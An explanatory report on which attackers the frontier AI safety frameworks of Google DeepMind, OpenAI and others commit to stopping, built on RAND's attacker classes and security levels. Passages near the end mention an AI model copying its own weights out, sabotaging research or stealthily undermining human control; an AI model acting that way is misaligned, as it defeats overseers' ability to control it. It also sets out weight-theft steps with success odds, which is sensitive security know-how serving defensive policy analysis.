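# Which attackers the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI developers cover

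## Safety frameworks, stolen weights and RAND's scale of attackers

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR, the research nonprofit that proposed the idea, counted twelve by the end of 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least twelve, more than double the number a year earlier. Developers use different names for them, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

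Eleven of the twelve policies include measures to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. A defence that stops a hobbyist may not even slow down an intelligence service, so security has to be judged against a particular attacker. The six companies named above differ considerably in which attackers they commit to stopping, which they mention without commitment, and which they leave out. Comparing them requires a common scale of attackers, and several developers borrow from the one published by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation.

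### How a capability threshold sets off protections

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes safety frameworks as nested if-then commitments. The developer identifies a way a model could contribute to a disaster, such as by coaching someone through making a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute in that way, and tests whether a model has reached it. If one has, the developer has committed to applying the protections its policy specifies for that threshold.

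Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys such a model, and to security controls during development. A model counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

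Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers had become more complete but still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Zhang adds that nobody knows whether developers would keep their commitments under pressure.

The protections come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with the model through the developer's own service. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches for and closes suspicious accounts. Security measures keep people from copying the weights.

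Most deployment safeguards work only because every request passes through machines that the developer controls. A thief who runs a copy of the model elsewhere faces no filter or monitoring and has no account for the developer to close. Refusals are part of the model, so they remain in the copy, but they are not much of an obstacle. Zhang points out, in discussing models whose weights are public, that a motivated person can train that behaviour away. The AI company Magic acknowledged in its policy that its deployment safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession".

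Using stolen weights is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with the cost of running a model of that generation, which it estimates at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or under $5 per million. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, and might be able to infer that from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that someone who steals a training technique still needs chips, data and engineers to build anything with it, whereas stolen weights provide a capability the thief can use immediately.

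A developer also cannot take back stolen weights. When RAND wrote its report, leading models had already leaked once, or twice on a looser count. The report cited press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A developer cannot take back weights it has published either, and guarding its own copy then achieves nothing, so the question of which attackers to stop applies only to weights that a developer keeps private.

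### The thief and the misuser

Developers use words like "actor" and "threat actor" both for thieves, who steal a model's weights, and for misusers, who do harm with the model's help. The novice in OpenAI's High threshold is a misuser. So are the "low to medium resourced actors" in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, since the company worries that a model might help them with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. But xAI meant a thief when it wrote in 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep critical model information from "a motivated non-state actor".

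The Emirati company G42 mentions state programs in two roles in a single entry of its framework, as quoted by METR. G42's third security level is for models that could "uplift state programs", and the weights of such models should withstand theft attempts made "with support from state programs". The first phrase refers to states that could get dangerous help from a model, and the second to states that support the theft of its weights. These could be the same state, but the wording doesn't require it.

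Someone may misuse a model through an ordinary account, while a thief may want to sell the weights, study them or post them online rather than build a weapon. Once the weights are online, anyone can misuse the model. A threshold about novices can therefore call for defences against experts. If a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, it hardly matters how skilled the person who leaked its weights was.

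People who misuse a model and people who steal its weights also need different descriptions. Zhang proposes profiling misusers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field (such as biology) and how long they are prepared to keep going. Thieves don't need that knowledge, so a description of them should cover skill at breaking in, money, time, equipment and whether they already have access. A developer that carefully describes the people its thresholds concern therefore still has to state which thieves its security should stop, and some developers never do.

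### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team used the interviews and the literature to compile a list of 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting outdated software to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

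| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers; wholly untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
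| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
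| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budgets rise from each class to the next by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100, so the classes are unevenly spaced. RAND calls them thresholds along a continuum. Each class includes the capacities of those below it. The titles are only intuitive examples, and a class's definition takes precedence over its title where they disagree.

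The scale ranks operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. A criminal group's operation is OC2 when it uses one standard attack against a thousand companies and OC3 when it spends months on a single target. An intelligence agency runs OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations rarely. RAND estimates that the top nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The levels are also defined by what an operation is *comparable to*, so a single hacker whose software does the work of ten experienced professionals would count as OC3.

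RAND's scale puts insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others with legitimate access, in the same class as crime syndicates, OC3, although a disgruntled researcher has no million dollars and may have no hacking skill. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. A claim to cover OC3 therefore refers to two different kinds of attacker, and a company could be well protected against one and badly protected against the other.

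### Security levels: the goal and the benchmark

RAND matched each class of attacker to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the attacker that a system at that level should probably stop. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that the team estimated to be the minimum needed to meet that goal.

| Level | Goal | Some measures from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
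| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on local devices, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
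| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations (OC5) | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines the higher security levels in less certain terms. A system at SL4 "can likely" stop most of the operations it is meant to stop, while at SL5 someone could "plausibly" claim that it does. RAND wrote in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community.

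For the benchmarks, the experts first scored every attack for every class of attacker. The team then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack it was meant to stop, and adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed slightly about SL3, and disagreed strongly about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

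RAND warns that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without overriding them. A company can reach a goal through measures that aren't listed. It can also meet every benchmark and still miss the goal, because attackers often have several independent ways to get the same file. Even excellent protection against malicious software doesn't stop a bribed engineer, and an attacker can steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server however well the other copies are protected.

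A developer that cites a security level may be adopting the goal, the list of measures, or both. The distinction matters most for Google. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records a footnote in which Google says it refers to RAND's goals and principles, not to the benchmarks. An outsider can at least look for the measures on a list, but a goal is about what would happen in an attack, so checking it takes a very good simulated attack or a real one.

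RAND has not revised the scale since 2024. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the original five attacker classes and security levels. They also added a parallel set of levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind a model, and renamed the older levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights. The new levels build on the old ones, and an organisation can aim at different levels for its weights and its algorithmic insights. SL3 for model weights in a framework is therefore what RAND now calls WSL3.

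*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry task force, translates SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, into specific controls meant to let developers reach it by 2028 or 2029. It keeps RAND's description of the OC5 attacker, including the 1,000 people and the $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also takes SL5 as the design target for buildings that would house finished models.

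### Four attackers

Four example attackers make it easier to see what a given promise covers.

- **The lone professional hacker** works alone for a few weeks with up to $10,000 and his own tools. He is OC2, and SL2 should probably stop him.
- **The organised criminal group** has ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. It is OC3 when it picks a target and persists, and SL3 is the level that answers it.
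- **The insider with access** is a researcher or engineer who already works with the weights. He too is OC3, on the strength of his access alone.
- **The state service** is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for it. It is OC4 in its ordinary operations and OC5 when the theft is among its government's highest priorities, so the answer is SL4 or SL5.

For example, the criminal group might attack a company with security no better than SL1, the kind of target RAND's experts had in mind when they scored the attacks. It could trick an employee into giving up a password, use that account to gain wider permissions on the network, and then look for a copy of the weights that someone left in a less secure place. RAND's scores translate into a range of probabilities for each step, and the last row of the table multiplies these ranges.

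| Step | Lone hacker (OC2) | Criminal group (OC3) | State service (OC4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive an employee | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Widen the access | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Exploit a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| All three, if independent | about 5–19% | about 26–60% | over 51% |

The low end for the group is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 26 percent. If five such groups tried independently, each with that chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 77 percent.

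These products are only illustrative, because RAND scored each attack separately and did not multiply the scores. Real steps are rarely independent, and the thieves would still have to get a very large file out of the building unnoticed. The OC3 scores also reflect whichever member of that mixed class is best at each attack, so they may overstate the criminal group's ability. Still, the large gap between the columns gives some idea of how exposed a developer remains when it plans only for the lone hacker.

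At SL2, the company would track copies of the weights across its network and require hardware security keys for sensitive actions. That would make the group's work harder, but SL2 is meant to stop an attacker with a hundredth of the group's budget. The SL3 benchmark adds measures against the steps of the attack. The company keeps the weights in central, restricted storage, which should eliminate stray copies. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, so control of a single account is no longer enough. Authorised staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult.

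The same measures would hinder an insider, who can skip the first two steps in the table because he already has the access that the criminals spend months trying to get. SL2 offers little protection against insiders. RAND says that the threat model for SL2 excludes them, and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Thiergart and colleagues would also count as an insider an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights out, though their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

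A state intelligence service can also bribe an employee or get its own agent hired. RAND's experts gave bribery a 60 to 80 percent chance of success in an ordinary state operation (OC4) and more than 80 percent in a top-priority one (OC5). They put the chance of getting an agent hired at 20 percent at most for a criminal group, about even for an ordinary state operation and more than 80 percent for a top-priority one. A developer whose policy covers insiders but excludes states therefore has to decide whether it covers an engineer who copies the weights for a foreign government.

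### Three ways to state coverage

A developer can state its coverage as a numbered security level. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended levels 2 to 4 for its various thresholds and tied them to RAND's levels. A number is compact, and it is fairly exact if the developer adopts RAND's definitions, because each RAND level corresponds to an attacking team with a given budget and length of time. The number alone can mislead when a developer uses its own definitions. G42 defines its security level 2 as protection that makes theft "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored organisations, while RAND's SL2 is aimed at a lone professional hacker.

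A framework can also name a class of attacker in words. Microsoft promised in its 2025 framework that models posing a high risk would have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This corresponds closely to OC3 and covers three of the four attackers, but not the state service. xAI's "motivated non-state actor" is harder to place. It excludes governments and includes the criminal group, but an employee with a grudge is also a non-state actor, and it isn't clear that xAI meant to include him. Such descriptions also leave out the attacker's budget and time, so two readers can picture quite different attackers.

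The remaining way is to list security practices without naming an attacker. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires six groups of practices for models at the High threshold, including access management, operational security and "defense in depth", which means several layers of protection in case one fails. An auditor can check whether each practice exists, but it is harder to infer from the list which attackers the practices would stop, because the same heading can describe very different amounts of protection. "Defense in depth" could mean the two independent layers that RAND lists for SL3 or the eight it lists for SL5.

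## How Google DeepMind assigns RAND levels to capability thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states which attackers it covers mostly through numbered security levels. The current version, 3.1, lists five capability thresholds that call for stronger protection, called Critical Capability Levels, and recommends a security level for each. Google recommends Security Level 2+, its own level based on RAND's SL2, for models that could seriously help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation of people. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that can automate a research team's work. Of these levels, only SL4 should stop an ordinary operation by a state service under RAND's definitions, so Google recommends protection against states at one of the five thresholds.

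### Four versions in two years

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* first appeared in May 2024. It had seven capability thresholds, covering autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and five security levels of Google's own, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. At level 1, Google would restrict access to the raw weights of its most valuable models. At level 2, hardly anyone outside the core research team would be able to access the weights on their own. At level 3, the people who still could would have to use hardened, closely logged workstations, and at level 4, humans would generally have no access to the weights at all. Citing an interim RAND paper, Google judged its level 1 roughly equal to RAND's level 3, its level 2 to RAND's 3 to 4, its level 3 to RAND's 4, and its level 4 to RAND's 5. Google left assigning security levels to the thresholds for a later version.

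Google named hardly any potential model thieves in the first version of its safety framework. The closest it came was "well-funded adversaries" at level 4. Levels 2 and 3 mainly restricted what Google's own researchers could do, so they would have hindered insiders in particular.

In February 2025 Google replaced its own scale with RAND's in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the first version to recommend a level for each misuse threshold and give a reason. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post announcing it, promised "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks). But SL2, which Google now recommended for CBRN and cyber, was below the lowest level it had defined above ordinary practice a year earlier. Version 1.0 had not promised a level for any threshold,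 so Google withdrew no promise by choosing SL2.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, did not change the RAND levels. Google merged two cyber thresholds into one and added a threshold for manipulation, also at SL2. It widened the CBRN threshold from help for a "low-resourced actor" to help for "low to medium resourced actors".

On April 17, 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security level for the misuse domains (CBRN, cyber and manipulation) from SL2 to SL2+. Google drew little attention to the change. A short addition to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 3.0, describes some new lower thresholds but doesn't mention the new security level.

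| Version | Threshold | Recommended level | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Seven thresholds | None | Google left the matching for later |
| 2.0, February 2025 | CBRN: significant help for a low-resourced actor towards a mass casualty event | SL2 | Theft could be highly damaging, but low-resourced actors are unlikely thieves |
| | Cyber: drastically cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | Attacks could multiply, but defences may improve too |
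| | Cyber: high-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost or less | SL2 | Fairly well-resourced attackers could hit critical targets more often, but defences may improve |
| | AI research: substantially faster progress, such as a doubling | SL3 | Whoever has the model could go on to build stronger ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
| | AI research: full automation at a competitive cost | SL4, to be adopted by the whole field | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities, perhaps with catastrophic results |
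| 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN: help for low to medium resourced actors, with severe harm | SL2 | Theft could be highly damaging, but the actors who gain most are unlikely to steal at OC3 level |
| | Cyber: help with high-impact attacks, with severe harm | SL2 | States may be interested, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security unwarranted |
| | Manipulation: substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2 | The harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself |
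| | AI research: substantially faster progress | SL3 | As in 2.0, but the speed-up will come from whole systems, so the weights alone matter less |
| | AI research: automation of any Google research team's work | SL4, to be adopted by the whole field | As in 2.0 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber and manipulation, as in 3.0 | 2+ | As in 3.0, almost word for word |
| | AI research: substantially faster progress | SL3 | As in 3.0 |
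| | AI research: automation of a team's work | SL4, to be adopted by the whole field | As in 3.0 |
| | Two Tracked Capability Levels | None | None |

Google raised the level for the three misuse thresholds from SL2 to 2+, but its explanations are almost the same as those it had given seven months before. The only change is in the CBRN entry, where it added "unauthorized modification" to theft and leaks as a danger. The explanations are all reasons not to set the level higher, and none of them explains why Google raised it.

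The levels for AI research have stayed at SL3 and SL4 since February 2025, but the thresholds that trigger them have changed. In version 1.0, the lower threshold was a model that could significantly speed up research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, it was a model that can or has done so, with a doubling as the example. Since version 3.0, it has been a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, with no number given. Taken literally, this means Google recommends SL3 only after the acceleration has happened, so the weights could have weaker protection throughout that period. However, Google sets alert thresholds a little below each Critical Capability Level so that it can prepare a response early, and it says it may apply protections before a model reaches the level.

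The Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN help for the same low to medium resourced actors. The other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out its undermining human control. Google recommends no security level for either. Its rule for accepting the CBRN risk refers to a recommended level "stated below", but none is stated, which leaves only Google's own judgement that the security is adequate.

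Level 2+ applies if Google classes a possible CBRN harm as severe, but no particular level applies if Google classes it as only significant. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI points out that Google does not explain the difference between severe and significant harm.

Version 3.1 was still the newest version of Google DeepMind's framework in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind lists nothing later on its framework page, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) also found no later version in late September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses version 3.1's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels.

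### What a recommended level amounts to

In footnote 6 of version 3.1, Google adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, as it has since version 2.0. "Security level N" means controls "generally aligned" with RAND's SL N, and Google expects the specific measures to change as the field learns more. SL3 in Google's framework therefore doesn't commit the company to any particular item on RAND's list, such as two independent layers of security.

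The levels are recommendations to the whole industry. Each is the minimum that Google thinks "the field of frontier AI should apply" to a model with the given ability. Google says that its own security may often exceed that minimum, and that the recommendations will do little good unless every leading developer follows them.

In version 3.1, Google ties further development and deployment to the recommended level, but it also accepts the risk if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as what competitors apply to similar models. The GovAI author is therefore generous in describing this version as committing Google to a higher standard.

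Google requires a safety case for deployment safeguards, which is a written argument that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. For security, it says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and other assessments. It does not promise a written argument that a model's weights are safe from any particular attacker. Without one, it is harder for Google to know whether it has reached a RAND level, and this matters more for a developer that has set the benchmarks aside.

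### Security Level 2+

RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3. Google made one by taking SL2 as a baseline and adding measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. It gives examples of what these may include:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
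- a rule that untrusted inputs run only in sandboxes, isolated environments where malicious code can do little damage
- red-teaming (simulated attacks) that imitates well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups, which stay hidden in a network for long periods and often work for states
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Several of these are close to items in RAND's benchmark for SL3. That is the first level at which RAND lists an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, in which an elite, well-funded outside team can see the system's design and code and tests insider threats. SL3 also includes frequent checks for intruders who are already inside. The review of training data is not on RAND's scale, which leaves out data poisoning because it is rarely part of a plan to steal weights. Google includes it because version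 3.1 also guards against people who alter a model without taking it.

The attackers that Google names for 2+ are roughly those in OC3, the class that SL3 should probably stop. The match can't be exact, because Google gives no budget or team size for its "well-resourced" outsiders, but OC3 attackers all seem to be either insiders or well-resourced non-state actors. Google also says it adopts RAND's goals, which define a level by the attacker it stops. A system that stopped the attackers Google names for 2+ would therefore have reached SL3, whatever measures it used.

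Google could answer that it never claims 2+ will stop OC3 attackers. RAND's goal for SL3 is a system that "can likely thwart" them, whereas Google's measures at 2+ are "designed to address risks" from them. A measure can address a risk by making theft slower or more likely to be discovered, and still fail more often than it succeeds. Google's change log makes a stronger claim, that 2+ is meant "to protect against" non-state actors and insiders, but it doesn't say how effective that protection is.

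The measures Google reserves for the next level support the weaker reading. Google says SL3 may add protections that "prevent unilateral access", harden infrastructure and keep data from leaving. Unilateral access means that one person can get at the weights without anyone else's approval. RAND says that cutting the number of people with authorised access and hardening the software they use to reach the weights are critical for reducing insider risk, and that both steps also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Google mentions access management and hardened interfaces as generally important for dangerous models, so 2+ may include them. But it doesn't list a ban on unilateral access among its examples for 2+, and in 2024 it judged its own version of that ban roughly equal to RAND's level 3 or 4.

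At 2+, Google has checked the background of an engineer who already works with the weights, an insider risk team looks for warning signs, and someone may notice an unusual transfer. If the engineer can still open the weights on his own, the defence depends on someone noticing in time. At SL3, he would also need a colleague's approval. This makes 2+ weaker than SL3 but better than SL2, whose threat model excludes him, and the GovAI author welcomes it for that reason. The fairest description of 2+ is SL2 with some of SL3's measures, aimed at SL3's attackers but without SL3's stated chance of stopping them.

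### Insiders who steal and insiders who misuse

Another statement about insiders in version 3.1 seems to conflict with this. At the end of its deployment rules for the misuse thresholds, Google says that its baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", effectively address the risk of insider misuse, and it requires no additional measures for now. Version 3.0 did not include this passage.

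Strictly speaking, the two statements concern different acts. Google can watch an employee who misuses a model inside the company and cut off his access, but it can do neither once an employee has stolen the weights and taken them elsewhere. A company can therefore reasonably spend more on preventing theft than on preventing misuse by its own staff. The passage also helps explain why internal use needs less protection, which Google should explain because it requires its deployment safeguards for misuse only when outsiders get the model.

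The statements are compatible but fit together poorly. Google lists background checks among both the baseline controls and the extra measures of level 2+. If it already had them, they add nothing at 2+, unless it means stricter checks for people with sensitive access. Both statements also rest on an estimate of how likely an employee is to turn against the company. Google considers the danger of theft serious enough to suggest a dedicated team, but it accepts the ordinary controls for misuse, even at thresholds where a model could contribute to severe harm.

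An engineer who wanted to help a terrorist group could steal the model or ask an internal copy the group's questions, and would presumably choose the less guarded route. Google may have good reasons to think that few employees could use an internal copy this way unnoticed, but it doesn't state those reasons.

### The CBRN reason: the people who gain and the people who steal

Google argues that a stolen or leaked model could do great damage because defences against some CBRN weapons are hard to build. But it also argues that the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3. Google therefore assigns CBRN a level below SL3.

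The last step works only if whoever steals the weights also uses them, but a criminal group might instead sell them or post them online. Google mentions leaks in the same entry, but the reason it gives for the level covers only theft by the eventual user.

A rough formula shows what is missing. Let *p* be the chance that a given class of attacker obtains the weights, and *q* the chance that the weights then reach someone who would use them for an attack. While the chances are small, the total risk is about

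*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + …

with one term for each class. For would-be attackers who steal the model themselves, *q* is close to 1, and Google argues that *p* is small. It says nothing about the other terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weak groups have a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights, while a criminal group has a 20 percent chance and would pass them on one time in ten. The criminal group then adds 2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the people Google has in mind.

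*q* is plausibly low for stronger thieves. A spy working for a rival company would lose his advantage if everyone had the model. A state would probably prefer to keep its copy secret, both to use it and to hide the theft. Even a criminal who steals for money might avoid buyers planning a biological attack, since selling to them would bring intelligence services after him. If so, the weights may well be stolen but would seldom spread further, and SL3 would mostly protect Google's commercial interests, which is not the purpose of a safety framework.

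The argument is weaker for thieves whose plan involves publication. A ransom threat works only if the group is willing to release the weights when Google refuses to pay, and an activist or an angry employee may want to publish them from the start. Thieves who intend to keep the weights secret may also fail to do so. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cites a report that WikiLeaks said it had obtained a trove of CIA hacking tools. A government that stole a model could lose it in the same way, and a single leak might be enough to make the weights public.

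Google also overlooks insiders when it argues from attackers' resources. RAND places insiders in OC3 for their access rather than their means, so a poorly funded group with one sympathiser on the right team is both a low-resourced actor and an OC3 threat. "Medium resourced" is also a loose term, and a medium-resourced group could easily have more than the $10,000 of an OC2 attacker. When Google widened the threshold in version 3.0 to include medium-resourced groups, it also narrowed its claim. It had previously said that low-resourced actors were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft, but now said only that the wider group was unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at OC3 level.

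Security Level 2+ answers part of this objection, because its added measures target criminal groups and insiders, who are the most likely to leak or sell a model. Perhaps Google raised the level for this reason. If so, it should have updated its stated justification, which still defends a level that doesn't cover these thieves. The new level also doesn't cover theft by a state. A leak is less likely after such a theft, but it would do just as much harm.

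### The cyber reason: states may want the model

For cyberattacks, Google recommends no more than RAND level 2+, though it acknowledges the main objection, that models that greatly help attackers "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". Its reasons are that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft, and that higher security would reduce innovation. This is the framework's clearest case of an attacker that Google mentions but does not cover.

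The argument has strengths. Defenders can use the same kind of model as attackers to find and fix flaws in their software, and they have no comparable defense against many biological weapons. A powerful intelligence service also has skilled hackers already, so a stolen model would add less to its abilities than to an amateur's. The security needed to stop such a service is expensive, and RAND says that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Even at SL4, a company could expect to stop most but not all of a state's standard operations, and a state that badly wanted the model could mount a stronger one. Google might therefore spend heavily and slow its research but still lose the weights.

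But adaptation takes time, and defenders can't respond to a theft until someone discovers it, which state hackers are good at preventing. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state could use the stolen model for a long time while the rest of the world had no reason to hurry. Defenders might still improve because similar models were on sale to everyone. In that case, the public release protects them, and the argument is that the theft adds little to what attackers already have. That may be true of some models, but Google would have to show it for each.

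Defenders may also fail to use the defences they have. RAND's list of ways to steal weights begins with attacks on software whose owner hasn't installed an existing fix. A hospital or water company that takes months to install updates gains little from a model that can write them in an hour.

Google makes its point about cost against all "higher levels of security" above 2+, but the point is stronger against SL4 than against SL3, because RAND places the big jump in lost productivity at SL4. SL3 would not stop a state, but it should stop most criminal groups, who have obvious uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Google mentions only states in its reasoning, so it doesn't explain why it shouldn't assign SL3 to the threshold. Google would also pay for the stronger security and wait longer for its research, while most of the benefit would go to other organisations, which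 would be the main victims of a stolen model and have no say in the decision.

Google was more tentative on this point in version 2.0, where it said that defences "may improve" and that the net costs of theft were "ambiguous". It described the attackers who would benefit as fairly well-resourced but did not mention states. Since then, Google has become more open about who might want the model and firmer in declining to protect against them.

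### Manipulation and AI research

For the manipulation threshold, Google argues that harm would build up more slowly than harm from a weapon and that society could defend itself against large-scale use, so costly security isn't worthwhile. This argument doesn't refer to any potential thief. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. Like the cyber argument, this one is weaker when a theft stays secret, because people can hardly resist a campaign they don't know about. It also doesn't explain why Google chose 2+ over SL2, so the decision to raise the security level for this threshold along with the other two looks more like a new general minimum than a fresh judgement about manipulation.

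The two research thresholds are the only ones for which Google's reasoning rests on what a thief could build with the stolen model. A model that speeds up AI research would help the thief make more capable models, including ones that cross all the other thresholds. Google recommends SL3 for such a model, and since version 3.0 it has given a reason not to recommend a higher level. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into a larger system of tools and working methods, so a thief with only the weights would have only part of what he needed. This is plausible for a criminal group, but a state or a large competitor could probably build the rest.

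For a model that can automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, Google recommends SL4 and accepts that this may substantially hinder innovation. It warns that a theft could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman systems in the wrong hands. It insists that the whole field must adopt this level. This condition makes some sense, because SL4 at one company achieves little if a state can steal an equally capable model from another, but it also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others.

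Google does not recommend SL5 for any capability threshold. A leading state might mount an OC5 operation against a model that could automate AI research, and SL4 is not designed to stop such an operation. Google may have left out SL5 because RAND said in 2024 that it was not yet achievable, but Google doesn't give this reason.

Applied to the four example attackers, with RAND's definitions for the numbered levels, the recommendations in version 3.1 cover the following.

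| Threshold | Level | Lone hacker | Criminal group | Insider | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber, manipulation | 2+ | Probably stopped | Extra measures, no stated chance of success | Extra measures, no stated chance of success | Not covered |
| Faster AI research | SL3 | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Not covered |
| Automated AI research | SL4 | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Most ordinary operations probably stopped, top-priority ones not covered |
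| Tracked Capability Levels | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### A model that copies itself out

Google also treats the model itself as a possible attacker. In the part of version 3.1 on AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), Google writes that security measures protect against "the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". Version 1.0 had a related threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google dropped it in version 2.0, saying that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk and that SL2 would be adequate against people who misused such a model.

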